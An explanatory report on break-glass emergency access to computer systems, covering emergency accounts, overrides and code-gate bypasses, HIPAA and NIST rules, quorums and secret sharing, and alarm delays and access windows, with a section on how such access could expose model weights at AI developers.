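# Break-glass emergency access and its potential for abuse at AI developers

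## What break-glass access is and why organisations keep it

Break-glass access is a way into a computer system that skips the normal approval or permission check in an emergency. Each use should trigger an alert and be reviewed afterwards, and the access should expire soon. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a Google handbook on secure systems, traces the name to fire alarms that tell people to break the glass in an emergency. Hospitals keep this kind of access for patient records, businesses for their administrator accounts, and software companies for urgent fixes that can't wait for a reviewer. Companies that develop AI models have much the same reasons to want it, and their break-glass access also covers the models themselves.

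Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 is an example of what organisations fear. During routine maintenance, someone issued a command to check the capacity of the company's backbone, the network that joins its data centres. The command instead cut every connection in the backbone, and a bug kept an audit tool from stopping it. Facebook (2021) explained in an engineering post the next day that its DNS servers, which translate web names into numerical addresses, withdraw their own addresses from the internet when they lose contact with the data centres. The servers did this during the outage, so nobody could reach them even though they were still running.

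Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres remotely because their normal route ran over the network that was down. Their out-of-band access, a separate connection for emergencies, was down too, and the loss of DNS had broken many of the internal tools they would have used to find the fault. The company sent people to the data centres, but this was slow because Facebook had made the buildings hard to enter and the machines inside hard to alter, even with physical access. Communications of the ACM reports that the outage began at about 11:39 a.m. Eastern time and ended that evening. It also cites news reports that engineers could not get into the data centres at all, whereas Facebook said that getting people in and working took extra time.

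The post still defends the hardening, on the grounds that much better everyday security is worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That is reasonable for a social network that loses an evening, but it would be harder to defend in an intensive care unit. Google had similar trouble in 2012. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) opens with how a company-wide announcement there set off a chain of failures involving the internal password manager, and the recovery required a power drill.

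### The trade

Standing access, the simplest way to let people into a system, is permission that a person holds all the time, whether or not they need it. It is convenient, but it lets an intruder with a stolen password or a disgruntled employee do damage at any hour. Just-in-time access reduces this risk by requiring a person to request permission for a stated purpose and granting it for a limited time. Multi-party authorization goes further by requiring at least one other person to approve a sensitive action. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security measures from the US standards institute NIST, calls the two-person version dual authorization and recommends it against insider threats. The same entry warns organisations to consider the risk of waiting for a second person when public safety needs an immediate response.

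Each of these improvements adds a new way to get locked out. Microsoft lists several for customers of Entra, its sign-in service. The outside service that verifies users' identities can go down, a phone network failure can stop administrators from completing their sign-in checks, or the last person with full powers can leave the company. A careful organisation can also lock itself out by following good advice. Suppose it abolishes standing access for its top administrators, so that each of them must request their powers and have someone approve the request. If nobody has named an approver, the default approvers are the administrators whose powers are currently active. Once no administrator's powers are active, nobody can approve a request.

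This is the main reason to keep break-glass access, and it gets stronger as ordinary controls get stricter. Peisert and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, make the general point that too little access amounts to a denial of service for people trying to do their jobs. (Denial of service usually means an attack that makes a system unusable. Here the security department does it.)

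A normal permission check stops a bad action before it happens. Break-glass access removes that check, so the organisation must rely on somebody noticing the action, working out who did it and holding that person to account. This is a loss even where everyone is honest, because the checks also catch mistakes. Facebook's outage began with a mistaken command that a working check would have blocked. Barrett and colleagues note that broad emergency access often bypasses some or all of a system's safety checks and so leaves more room for human error, and the people using it tend to be tired and in a hurry.

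The replacement is also only as good as the evidence it leaves. If the emergency route opens a general command line, a log entry recording that someone opened it shows little of what they did next.

### Three things that share the name

People use "break-glass" for at least three mechanisms, and the differences matter for what an alarm or a time limit can achieve.

One kind of break-glass access is the emergency account, a highly privileged account that sits unused until normal ways of signing in or getting approval fail. Microsoft tells customers to create two or more. These accounts should not depend on any outside sign-in service, and they should use a different method of proving identity from the one administrators use every day, so that one failure doesn't disable both. Customers should also exempt them from any sign-in policy that might block them in a crisis, and give them the top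 administrator role permanently. An emergency account is therefore standing access, about the most powerful the organisation has. The only safeguards against everyday use are that the credential is kept in a safe and that each sign-in should trigger an alert.

NIST and Microsoft use the term "emergency account" differently. In the NIST catalogue, it means an account that an organisation activates quickly during a crisis, possibly without the usual authorisation, and that the system automatically removes or disables after a set period. The catalogue distinguishes these from accounts of last resort, which stay available indefinitely. Microsoft's emergency accounts are accounts of last resort in NIST's sense. A company could therefore truthfully report that its emergency accounts expire automatically even though its most powerful credential, an account of last resort, never expires.

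With an override, the user signs in as themselves, asks for something and is refused, but can choose to go ahead anyway. If they do, the system records the decision and the reason they gave. The standard example is a doctor opening the record of a patient who isn't on her list. An override usually opens much less than an emergency account does (one record, say, rather than the whole database), and it ties the act to a named person. It is also far easier to use, because the user doesn't have to fetch a key from a safe or get anyone else's agreement, so it will be used far more.

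The remaining form of break-glass access bypasses checks on code. Many software companies allow only reviewed programs to run on their live systems. According to a Google document last updated in May 2024, the company's internal check, Binary Authorization for Borg, makes sure that someone has reviewed and approved production software before it runs. Google presents it as a protection against its own insiders, particularly where the code can reach sensitive data. Google also sells a check of this kind to cloud customers and lets them bypass it. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* explains that there may not be time to complete the required steps for an emergency fix. An engineer can add a breakglass flag to the request, and the blocked program runs. The system logs the event automatically, even if the program would have passed the check without the flag, according to Google Cloud's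 *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)*.

When an engineer bypasses a gate, the program they let through keeps running with its own access even after their session ends. The other two forms, emergency accounts and overrides, let in a person, who eventually leaves. Time limits on people's access therefore address only part of the problem if the code they let in has no time limit.

### Allow first, judge later

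Break-glass access has its roots in hospital records. An unconscious patient may arrive when the doctor on duty has no permission to open their record and the person who could grant it is asleep. Refusing access would protect the patient's privacy, but the patient could die as a result.

Dean Povey, a computer scientist, set out the general argument for this kind of access in 1999 and called it optimistic security. In his example, an employee with a deadline comes in early, finds that someone has changed the printer settings, and can't find the administrator. Letting staff edit the settings file would normally be unacceptable, but in this case refusing does more harm than the edit would. In *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, Povey (1999) complains that security systems rarely count the risk of *not* granting access. He sorts actions into legitimate ones, which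 the rules allow; dangerous ones, which the rules forbid outright; and questionable ones, which may be proper but need powers the user doesn't normally have. A conventional system allows only the legitimate actions. Povey's would also allow the questionable ones, record them, and let the administrator decide later whether they were reasonable.

The scheme assumes that users generally behave well and seldom need the privilege, and that an administrator can repair whatever goes wrong. He wrote that without further limits it is plainly open to abuse, so he proposed making actions reversible. Every action allowed on these terms must have a compensating action that restores the data to a valid state, and the system must keep a log that nobody can edit, with enough detail to reconstruct the action and undo it. He built a prototype for Solaris, called tudo, that recorded changes to files so that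 an administrator could roll them back.

Povey's argument depends mainly on reversibility, which is also its weakest point outside his own setting. He was extending a model by Clark and Wilson, who wanted to keep commercial data correct and contrasted this with the military's aim of keeping data secret. An administrator can restore a printer file but can't make disclosed data secret again. Povey thought his approach suited health care, where work is collaborative and urgent, but was a poor fit for accounting because of fraud. He seems right about health care when staff change records, but they also read them, and a nurse who has looked up a neighbour's diagnosis can't unread it. The hospital can only try to catch and punish the snooper.

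So the case for granting emergency access first and reviewing its use later is strong where the damage can be undone, and weaker where it can't. Where the damage is irreversible, the case depends entirely on whether the review happens and whether the person who used the access has any reason to fear it.

### What the rules require

In the United States, the security rule under the health privacy law HIPAA has required emergency access to electronic patient records since regulators published it in 2003. The current wording, which eCFR's *Technical safeguards* gives as of 9 July 2026, is a single sentence requiring organisations to establish, and use as needed, "procedures for obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during an emergency". It doesn't require an alarm, a time limit or a review, and it doesn't define an emergency.

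The same section also requires a unique identifier for each user, so that a hospital can trace activity to a person, and a separate standard on audit controls requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems holding patient data. That standard doesn't single out emergency use. A hospital could have an emergency procedure that opens any record to any clinician and still comply with HIPAA, provided that it keeps logs and examines them in some way. HIPAA treats emergency access mainly as something patients need, and leaves the hospital to work out how to police it.

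The NIST catalogue comes closer to describing break-glass access in full. One measure has the system shut off emergency accounts automatically after a set time, rather than leaving the timing to an administrator. Another provides for an "audited override" of access controls in situations such as a threat to human life or to an organisation's critical work. The catalogue also lists emergency accounts among the types that an organisation may wish to prohibit. NIST last amended it in August 2025, in a minor release that did not change the text of these measures.

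But the measures let each organisation decide how long an emergency account lasts, which conditions justify an override and which roles may use one. This is sensible, and probably unavoidable, in a catalogue that has to suit many kinds of organisation. However, an auditor who checks compliance is then checking the organisation against its own choices, and in most organisations senior managers approve those choices.

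### What lies behind the glass at an AI developer

Neither text discusses AI models specifically, and understanding what is at stake with them requires three terms. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up. They are stored as files, and anyone with a copy can run or alter the model without the company that trained it seeing. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. It takes far less computing power than training one from scratch, and it can add or remove trained behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests. An unrestricted variant is a version of a model without the trained refusals of the released one. Developers often call it a "helpful-only" model and have legitimate uses for it in research and testing.

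All three forms of break-glass access could matter at an AI developer. An emergency account might reach the storage that holds the weights, an override might let one person read them, and a bypassed gate might start a training job that nobody has reviewed. A company can delete an unrestricted model variant that it still controls, so training one is at least partly reversible in Povey's terms. Copying weights to somewhere the company doesn't control is much more like reading the neighbour's diagnosis, which can't be undone. A developer that followed Povey's scheme might well put such copying in the dangerous class and allow no emergency route to it.

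Where such a route exists, its safety depends on the people who receive the alerts and review its use. Microsoft recommends that alerts go to the other administrators and that a team examine each use of an emergency account afterwards. Google Cloud notes that the customer's incident response team can review deployments that skipped the deployment gate. These checks work tolerably well when a junior engineer uses emergency access at night and has to explain it in the morning. They may not work when the person using it is in charge of everyone who receives the alerts, because the reviewers are employees who answer to managers.

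## How emergency access is granted

Whether one person can open emergency access alone depends on the steps required. An administrator has to fetch a key from a safe to use an emergency account. A doctor who wants an override clicks a button and gives a reason, while an engineer at Google usually needs a colleague to approve the request.

### Emergency accounts

Most of the work on an emergency account happens before any emergency. Microsoft advises Entra customers to create the accounts in Microsoft's own cloud, so that they keep working when the customer's sign-in servers fail. Each account should have a passkey, typically on a hardware security key, a small device that proves identity by cryptography and leaves no password to steal. The keys should be kept in fireproof safes in separate places, where several administrators can reach them. The credentials must never expire or be removed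 by automatic clean-ups of unused accounts.

When normal sign-in fails, an authorised person opens the safe, takes out the key, and uses it to sign in to the emergency account on a computer set aside for sensitive administration. The account's permissions are already active, so nobody has to approve anything first.

Google similarly advises its cloud customers to have two to five emergency accounts. Each should have at least two security keys, so that one broken key doesn't lock everyone out. Google also recommends keeping the password and the keys in different places, and using physical storage instead of a software password manager.

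Microsoft's default is a shared emergency account that isn't assigned to any individual. It stays usable when an employee leaves, but the log records only that the account signed in, so someone has to work out who had the key. Microsoft also allows a separate emergency account for each administrator, which it says promotes accountability. The shared account is simpler for an organisation that mainly fears outages. An organisation that also worries about misuse by its own staff would do better with individual accounts, or at least with a safe that records who opened it.

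Customers can write their own sign-in rules in Entra, such as allowing administrators to sign in only from approved devices. Microsoft's guidance exempts emergency accounts from these rules, which makes it harder to ensure that people use the accounts only from the designated computer, as Microsoft wants. A rule enforcing this could also lock the account out when it's needed, so the organisation may have to rely on people to follow the instruction.

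Emergency accounts used to have broader exemptions. According to Truesec's *How to Securely Manage Your Emergency Accounts in Microsoft Azure*, organisations often exempted them from multi-factor sign-in, which requires a second proof of identity, and relied on a long password alone. In its 2024 guidance, Microsoft still allowed passwords and told customers to exempt at least one emergency account from all their conditional sign-in rules.

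Microsoft has since made multi-factor sign-in compulsory for its administration tools, with no exception for emergency accounts. The requirement began in October 2024 with the main web portals and extended to the Microsoft 365 administration site starting in February 2025. A second phase began in October 2025 and covers command-line and automated tools when they create, change or delete resources. Customers with complex systems could postpone that phase until 1 July 2026. Customers can't waive the requirement through their own rules, but they can meet it with a passkey or a certificate. They can also ask Microsoft's support staff to lift the second phase temporarily, but the request has to come from a Global Administrator, the top role in Entra, so this is little help if the Global Administrators can't sign in.

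Hardware keys are better suited to storage in a safe than the alternatives. NVISO's *Emergency accounts last call* (2024) points out that a sign-in method tied to a phone or laptop requires someone to keep the device charged and maintained. Certificates need working infrastructure to validate them, and that infrastructure can fail in an outage.

These arrangements can stop working unnoticed because nobody uses the accounts. Microsoft therefore asks for a drill at least every 90 days and after changes in IT staff. In the drill, someone signs in, performs an administrative task and checks the list of people allowed to use the account. The organisation should also change the safe's combination when someone who knows it leaves. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that an organisation that skips the drills may discover in a crisis that the credentials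 have expired or that someone has disabled the accounts.

### Overrides

Most large organisations attach permissions to roles, such as nurse or surgeon, and the system checks each request against the requester's roles. This is role-based access control (RBAC), and it ordinarily gives one of two answers, grant or deny. In *How to securely break into RBAC*, Ferreira, Chadwick and colleagues (2009) added a third answer, permission to break the glass, and called the result BTG-RBAC.

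When a doctor asks for a record and the normal check fails, the system looks for a second permission, which lets her override the refusal for that action. If her role lacks it, the refusal is final. Otherwise the screen tells her that she has no access but can break the glass, and that she will have to answer for it. If she goes ahead, the system opens the record and carries out obligations, which are actions attached to the grant. *Break the Glass policies*, Chadwick's message to a mailing list of the standards body OASIS, gives examples such as writing an audit record, emailing the user's manager, or resetting the glass after 30 minutes.

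Ferreira and Lenzini, in *Comparing and Integrating Break-the-Glass and Delegation in Role-based Access Control for Healthcare*, write the rule formally. Let π be the policy, a list of which user holds which permission, and let BTG(p) be the permission to break the glass on p. User u gets access if

(u, p) is in π, or (u, BTG(p)) is in π and u confirms.

So somebody must have granted BTG(p) beforehand, and the user holds it all the time. Ferreira and Lenzini give the example of Dr Mario, who occasionally stands in for a colleague. If the policy lets him break the glass on the colleague's patients, he can do it even on days when the colleague is at work.

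Ferreira and Lenzini also found a weakness in the original model that they thought invited abuse. Once one doctor had broken the glass, it stayed broken until someone reset it, and in the meantime others in the same role could get access without triggering any obligations. In Ferreira and Lenzini's version, the glass doesn't stay broken, so each user has to break it themselves.

*Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass* (Brucker and Petritsch, 2009) starts from the organisation's policy instead of the individual user. It adds a set of emergency levels to the regular policy, each of which allows everything the regular policy does and more. A level has no effect until an authorised person activates it. When the regular policy refuses a request, the system tries the active levels, beginning with those closest to the regular policy, and applies the obligations of the first one that allows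 the request. The user usually has to confirm, but a level meant for a major disaster can omit this step. The power to activate levels needs guarding as closely as the records do, since whoever holds it can widen access for many people at once.

In their design, the system must refuse access if it can't carry out every obligation. This rule makes sense where secrecy matters most, because it prevents unlogged access. But if a hospital's logging server failed, the rule would lock out a doctor treating a patient. An organisation has to decide in advance whether to allow unlogged access or refuse access when logging fails, and it can choose differently for different kinds of data.

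A hospital study provides some evidence on how people respond to the warning screen. Portuguese law restricts access to genetic information, so Hospital São João in Porto named 11 doctors who could open genetic reports directly and gave others an override. *A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare* (Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues) covers the first 15 weeks, from May to August 2009. Users outside the authorised group tried to open genetic reports 385 times. After the warning, they went ahead in 208 cases (54%) and stopped in 177 (46%), sometimes by closing the browser. Superiors received a weekly email listing the attempts.

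Farinha and colleagues took this to mean that the warning filters out unauthorised access. It does suggest that people read the screen, but it doesn't show that the right people stopped, because these figures would also count as a success a doctor who needed a report but gave up for fear of the email to her boss. Farinha and colleagues acknowledge that some users might have taken the warning for a software fault and tried several times in a row. They also left a proper analysis of the justifications for later.

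### Google's production systems

Google aims to remove most of the everyday reasons for a person to have access to its live systems. Google (2024) says that changes to a live service should come from automation, pass a software check first, or go through an audited emergency route.

An engineer who needs to intervene normally uses a safe proxy, a program that runs commands on the engineer's behalf and accepts only those on a fixed list. Harmless commands, such as checking how much computing power a service is using, run immediately, but risky ones, such as deleting data or shutting down a service, need approval from a second authorised person.

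If the proxy can't do the job, the engineer can ask to join the role that runs the service. The request needs a business reason and an approver, and the membership usually lasts less than a day. For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason must refer to an ongoing production emergency. This makes the request easier to judge, because the approver can check whether the emergency exists.

An open command line on a production machine is especially dangerous because it lets an engineer do almost anything. Google has removed it for most staff. Engineers who need it in an emergency must give a reason and get approval, and the system logs a complete transcript of the session. Google previously relied more on logging commands and using software to check them for malicious behaviour. It concedes that such detection is reactive and that people can evade it. Requiring approval beforehand avoids some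 of that problem, but only if the approver reviews the request.

Google says that nobody can access its most security-critical services alone, even in an emergency, and that a security team audits every grant of access. The one exception is that if Google has locked itself out, one person may open a command line without approval. Google creates the keys for this in a separate, auditable process and stores them offline on tamper-resistant hardware. The system still logs a transcript of every session.

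This is Google's own description, from June 2024, and the company says some services take longer than others to adopt the controls. The design is still useful, mainly because it separates two kinds of emergency. When a service has failed but the approval system works, an engineer still needs a second person's approval. An engineer can act alone only to recover from a lockout.

### Requiring several people

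Google's rule of one requester and one approver is a simple quorum. In a k-of-n quorum, any k of the n custodians (people who hold the credential or a share of it) must act together to open emergency access. A computer can enforce this by counting approvals and opening access at the kth. The other method is secret sharing, which splits the credential itself.

The standard method, Shamir's secret sharing, is easiest to understand with a quorum of two. If the secret is the number 7, the system picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each custodian a different point on it, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two custodians can draw the line through their points and find the 7. One custodian alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. A quorum of three uses a parabola instead of a line, and a quorum of k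 uses a polynomial of degree k − 1 with random coefficients apart from the secret itself. Real systems use whole-number arithmetic that wraps round at a large prime, so that fewer than k points give no information about the secret.

Microsoft's 2024 guidance described a cruder way of splitting a credential. Organisations that used a password for an emergency account usually wrote it in two or three parts on separate pieces of paper and kept them in separate safes. Recovering the password requires every part, so one inaccessible safe locks everyone out. Each part also reveals some of the password. With secret sharing, a company can lose a share or two and still recover the credential, and a thief with too few shares learns nothing about it.

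Hardware keys removed even this crude protection, because a security key can't be split between people the way a written password can. If any of five administrators can open the safe and use the key, the quorum is 1-of-5. The new rule protects emergency accounts much better against outsiders, but it may have weakened a check on insiders. An organisation can restore that check by, for example, giving one person the safe's combination and another the key's PIN.

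How large should the quorum be? If each of n custodians is available with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least k of them are available is

P = Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n. Take five custodians, each reachable in an emergency with probability 0.8. Suppose also that each would go along with an improper request with probability 0.1. The same formula, with 0.1 in place of 0.8, gives the chance that such a request succeeds.

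| Quorum | Access opens in a real emergency | Improper request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 0.9997 | 0.41 |
| 2-of-5 | 0.993 | 0.081 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.942 | 0.0086 |

Requiring two custodians instead of one cuts the success rate of improper requests by a factor of about five and lowers availability by less than one percentage point. Requiring a third cuts the success rate by almost another factor of ten, but access then fails in about one in 17 emergencies. A hospital probably couldn't accept that failure rate, but a company might if it is guarding something it can't get back once copied.

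The figures apply only if the person making the improper request isn't a custodian. If she is, she already has one of the three votes and needs only two of the other four, which raises her chance from 0.0086 to about 0.052. A quorum should therefore exclude the requester, or require one more person when the requester is a custodian.

The table assumes that custodians are independent of one another, which may not be true. An outage that takes down the phone network makes all five hard to reach at once. In the extreme case where they are always all reachable or all unreachable, the probability of getting access is 0.8 whatever the quorum. Custodians' responses to improper requests can also be correlated. Suppose that one improper request in 20 comes with enough pressure, perhaps from a superior, that each custodian agrees with probability 0.9, and that the probability is 0.058 for the rest,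 which keeps the average at 0.1. An improper request to a 3-of-5 quorum then succeeds about 5% of the time, six times the rate in the table. Adding custodians who answer to the same boss would do little to lower that rate.

### Theft by outsiders

Emergency credentials are also worth stealing because an emergency account combines permanent top-level powers with exemptions from rules that might stop a stranger signing in. A shared account has no owner who would notice unusual activity. Brucker and Petritsch counted the loss or theft of accounts prepared in advance as a security threat in itself, and preferred overrides partly for that reason.

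Tools that manage the credential can also become targets. Google advises its cloud customers against using software that automatically changes the passwords of emergency accounts. The software needs a top administrator's powers to change a top administrator's password, so an attacker who takes it over gains those powers.

*The Data Enclave Advantage* (Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson, 2025) cites a breach at Microsoft as evidence of the danger. The attackers got into an old test account that had access to an application with elevated permissions. They used that access to create malicious applications and then to reach corporate mailboxes. The paper says they exploited exactly the type of elevated access that organisations keep for emergencies. But they got in through a test account, and none of the incidents in the paper began with the theft of an emergency credential. The breach is relevant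 because emergency accounts also have the powerful standing access that helped the attackers.

Another of their cases is the theft of data from customers of the cloud company Snowflake, whose accounts were more like the old password-only emergency accounts. The attackers signed in with passwords that malware had stolen, and the accounts had no second check. Malware can copy even a long password, but a hardware key kept in a safe is a good defence against this, which is a strong argument for Microsoft's rule change.

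### Should an emergency account hold any power in advance?

Bistolfi and colleagues go further and propose removing standing access from emergency accounts altogether. In their scheme, the account can only request temporary powerful access. Several people must approve the request, and the system withdraws the access automatically when the time is up. A stolen credential would then be nearly useless on its own. Two of the three authors work at a start-up, AlienGiraffe AI, and the paper proposes a design for temporary access to data, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

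Microsoft tells customers to give emergency accounts permissions that are always on, and not to use time-restricted activation for them. This is because if a lockout left nobody able to approve requests, an emergency account that had to request activation would be locked out too.

Microsoft is right about that case, but most emergencies leave the approval system running. In those, Bistolfi and colleagues have the stronger argument, because an engineer repairing a broken service at night can still get temporary access from a colleague. Google's design covers both situations by requiring approval in ordinary emergencies and keeping offline keys for lockouts.

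The lockout credential can carry permanent powers and still require several people to use it, because secret sharing doesn't depend on the company's approval system. Three custodians can meet and combine their shares on an offline computer. Anyone who sees the rebuilt credential could keep a copy, so the company has to replace it afterwards. Bringing the custodians together also takes time during an outage.

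For an AI developer, the delay may be worth accepting. An administrator with enough power to repair the sign-in system can often grant themselves other permissions, possibly including access to the storage that holds the model weights.

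## Alarms and time limits

After someone opens emergency access, an alarm can alert others to stop misuse while it is happening, and a time limit ends the access even if nobody responds. Both tend to work more slowly than their settings suggest, and neither undoes what the person has already done.

### From the sign-in to the alert

Microsoft's published instructions for Entra cover the first steps of an alarm. When someone signs in to an emergency account, Entra records the sign-in and sends the record to Azure Monitor, a service that stores and searches logs. The customer writes a rule there that searches for sign-ins by the emergency accounts and raises an alert if it finds any. Microsoft tells customers to mark the alert as critical and send it to other administrators by email, text message, push notification or phone call.

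The threshold can be zero because nobody should use these accounts outside emergencies and drills. Microsoft also recommends a high-priority alert whenever someone changes an emergency account's password, role or sign-in method. The sample rule searches only the sign-in log, so it wouldn't catch those changes, and the customer has to write another rule for them.

The record takes time to reach the rule because it passes through a queue and several processing steps, and Microsoft warns that a delay in the underlying systems can hold it up. A contributor to a Microsoft forum thread, *How long does/should a Sign-In Log take to show in Sign-In Logs?*, told users in 2025 to expect 5 to 15 minutes, with no strict promise from Microsoft. Some other logs are slower. Microsoft gives 3 to 20 minutes for Azure's activity logs, which record administrative changes to cloud resources. For email and shared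 files, michev.info's *Microsoft 365/Azure AD audit logs and reports latency data* gives a typical delay of 60 to 90 minutes. The rule also runs only at intervals, such as every five minutes in one Microsoft engineer's example. When a customer first connects Entra's logs to Azure Monitor, the logs can take up to three days to appear, and a new alarm may not work until they do.

Sometimes the log record that should trigger an alarm never arrives. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* describes a bug in Microsoft's monitoring agents that began losing log data on 2 September 2024, some of it permanently. The partial loss lasted more than two weeks, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Heimdal Security, a security vendor summarising Microsoft's preliminary review, lists Entra sign-in logs and data sent to Azure Monitor among the records that may be incomplete. The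 alarm described above depends on both, so an emergency sign-in during those weeks might have raised no alert.

The alarm can also fail in the same outage that made someone open the emergency account. When Google Cloud went down on 12 June 2025, some customers lost the monitoring they ran on it. Google's own status service also went down, and the company posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began, according to its incident report, which its customer Ventrata reposted. Grafana (2025), a monitoring company, warned that the outage might affect its alerting in every region, even for customers whose Grafana systems ran on Amazon's or Microsoft's clouds, because Grafana still depended on Google's. An organisation therefore has to check its suppliers' dependencies as well as its own.

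A broken alarm on an emergency account is hard to notice, because a working alarm is also silent when nobody uses the account. Azure Monitor customers can search for machines that have stopped sending data, but this won't find a machine that is losing only some of its records. Microsoft therefore wants the 90-day drill to confirm that both the account and the alert work. A fault that appears the day after a drill could still go unnoticed for almost three months. Testing more often would shorten that gap, but it would also get people used to ignoring the alert.

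### From the alert to the response

A prompt alert doesn't help if nobody acts on it. In March 2023, an employee of Capita, a British outsourcing company, unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. The attack came from outside and didn't involve emergency access, but a response to any alarm could be delayed in the same way. According to *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), published by the ICO, the British data protection regulator, a high-priority alert went off within 10 minutes, but Capita took 58 hours to isolate the device, against its own target of one hour. Its security centre was understaffed and had missed its response targets by a wide margin for at least six months. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the centre is understood to have had one analyst per shift.

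The attackers took nearly a terabyte of data on 29 and 30 March, several days after Capita had isolated the device. By then they no longer needed the device, because they had administrator permissions and had moved into other parts of the network. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the ICO believed that isolating the device within four hours would probably have kept them from gaining those permissions.

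Whoever receives an alert about an emergency account has to decide whether it comes from a drill, a real emergency or misuse. Microsoft leaves this decision to the review afterwards, but the alert can only help stop misuse if someone decides while the session is still open. The quickest way is to compare the alert with a list of declared incidents and scheduled drills. Google makes this comparison easy by requiring requests for its more sensitive services to cite an ongoing emergency. Without such a reference, the recipient has to phone colleagues who are busy with the outage.

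Frequent false alarms make a quick response less likely. Emergency accounts produce few, since testing two accounts every 90 days generates about eight expected alerts a year. Overrides can be much more frequent. Users at the Porto hospital made about 14 a week for genetic reports alone, and nobody would keep investigating that many text messages as they arrived. The hospital's weekly email to superiors is a sensible alternative, but it can't stop misuse in progress.

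The person who receives the alarm may also be reluctant to respond, particularly if they work for the person who signed in. If the head of infrastructure has opened the account during an outage, a junior administrator would have to cut off her boss on a suspicion, and would be blamed for prolonging the outage if she was wrong. At Google, security teams outside the core engineering and operations groups first investigate suspected violations, and some detection systems can revoke access automatically. Automatic revocation spares a subordinate the decision, though it could also lock out someone who is fixing a real fault. Some organisations might prefer to send the alarm outside the company as well.

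Finally, the person responding needs sufficient permissions to end the session. Microsoft notes that disabling an administrator's account requires the Privileged Authentication Administrator role or an equivalent one. In a full lockout, nobody can sign in to an ordinary account with that role, so the second emergency account may be the only way to stop misuse of the first. This is a good reason to give the two accounts' keys to different people.

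### When an alarm can prevent harm

Let *d* be the delay before the alert reaches someone, *r* the time from then until the access actually stops, and *h* the time the harmful act takes, counted from the sign-in. The alarm can prevent the harm only if

*d* + *r* < *h*.

If the sum is larger, the alarm only records what happened. It may still deter people who expect to be punished.

Suppose someone starts copying 500 GB (4,000 gigabits) of data as soon as they sign in. The alert takes 10 minutes to arrive, the recipient needs 20 minutes to see it and check it against declared incidents, and the order to end the session takes 15 minutes to work, for a total of 45 minutes. At 1 gigabit per second, the copy takes about 67 minutes, so the alarm can stop it before it finishes. At 10 gigabits per second, the copy takes about 7 minutes and finishes before the alert arrives.

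Even in the slower case, about two-thirds of the data has been taken by the time the session ends. An incomplete copy of a model's weights is probably worth much less than a complete one, but losing two-thirds of a hospital's patient records is a disaster. For a doctor snooping on a single record, *h* is a few seconds, so no alarm that relies on a person can meet the condition.

Ending the session could also take longer than 15 minutes on many systems. When a user signs in, Entra issues a token, which applications accept as proof of permission until it expires. Microsoft has a system, first introduced for its email, chat and file-sharing services, for telling applications to reject a token early. It is meant to work almost at once but can take up to 15 minutes. If an application doesn't support it, a user whose account has been disabled keeps access until the token expires, which by default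 can take an hour. In the example, that would raise the total to 90 minutes, enough time for the slower copy to succeed too.

An organisation can shorten *d* with faster logs and *r* with a staffed duty desk, but people still need roughly a few minutes to read and judge an alert. To stop a copy that would finish sooner, it has to lengthen *h*. With a 45-minute response, an egress limit of about 1.5 gigabits per second would be just slow enough to keep the 500 GB copy from finishing first.

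### How long the window lasts

A time limit takes effect without anyone having to respond. The access window, the time from when emergency access opens until it expires, varies widely between systems. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes the options for customers who use Entra to grant temporary permissions in its cloud. Entra can make someone a member of a privileged group for between 30 minutes and 24 hours, and members can open sessions in an AWS account lasting between 1 and 12 hours. AWS says long sessions are convenient because they interrupt users less often, but advises against making them longer than the role needs.

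| Kind of access | Published length | Reason or advice |
|---|---|---|
| Google, temporary role membership | Typically under a day | Staff get access only for as long as they need it |
| Entra, temporary group membership | 30 minutes to 24 hours, 8 hours by default | The customer decides |
| AWS, session in an account | 1 to 12 hours, 1 hour by default | Convenience, weighed against risk |
| Entra, access token | 1 hour by default, up to 28 hours where early rejection works | Longer tokens make applications more stable |
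| Entra, emergency account | No limit | The account must work in any lockout |

Australia's national health record system is at the long end, with emergency access that stays open for five days.

Microsoft chose the 28-hour token deliberately. It tried shorter tokens and found that they made its services less reliable and more annoying to use without removing the risk. It now relies on events, such as an administrator disabling the account, to end access early. This works well when somebody triggers the event, but if the alarm fails and nobody does, the session can run for more than a day.

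Access can also last longer than the configured time limit. In AWS's example, an administrator allows one hour of group membership and one-hour sessions. After the membership expires, the user can keep access to applications for up to another hour. A session opened at the end of that hour runs for its full hour, so access can last three hours. With the maximum session length of 12 hours, the same one-hour grant could give 14 hours of access. AWS corrected its own account of these windows in June 2025.

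In the copying example, a window that actually closed after an hour would interrupt the 67-minute copy, but a three-hour window would not. None of the windows in the table would stop the 7-minute copy.

### Closing the window

The simplest way to close a session is to let it expire, but revoking it ends it early. AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access* recommends revoking an outside supplier's temporary access when there is a security concern or when the work finishes early. An organisation could apply the same rule to its own engineers.

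Revoking one person's access can interrupt other people's work. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a command that blocks every session that began in a given role before a certain moment. If several engineers are using that role to repair an outage, using the command to stop one of them stops them all until they sign in again. The suspect can also sign in again unless the administrator removes their permission to use the role. The command doesn't affect long-term credentials. Ending a user's sign-in to the AWS portal is less disruptive, but sessions already open in AWS accounts can continue for up to 12 hours, according to AWS.

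If the user has seen a password that doesn't expire, the organisation has to change it. AWS's *Temporary Elevated Access Management* asks customers whether this happens automatically after each use. In its 2024 guidance, Microsoft told customers to update emergency accounts' credentials at every 90-day check, but its current list omits this step. This makes some sense for hardware keys, which are hard to copy, but the organisation still needs to return the key to the safe and check that nobody has added another sign-in method to the account.

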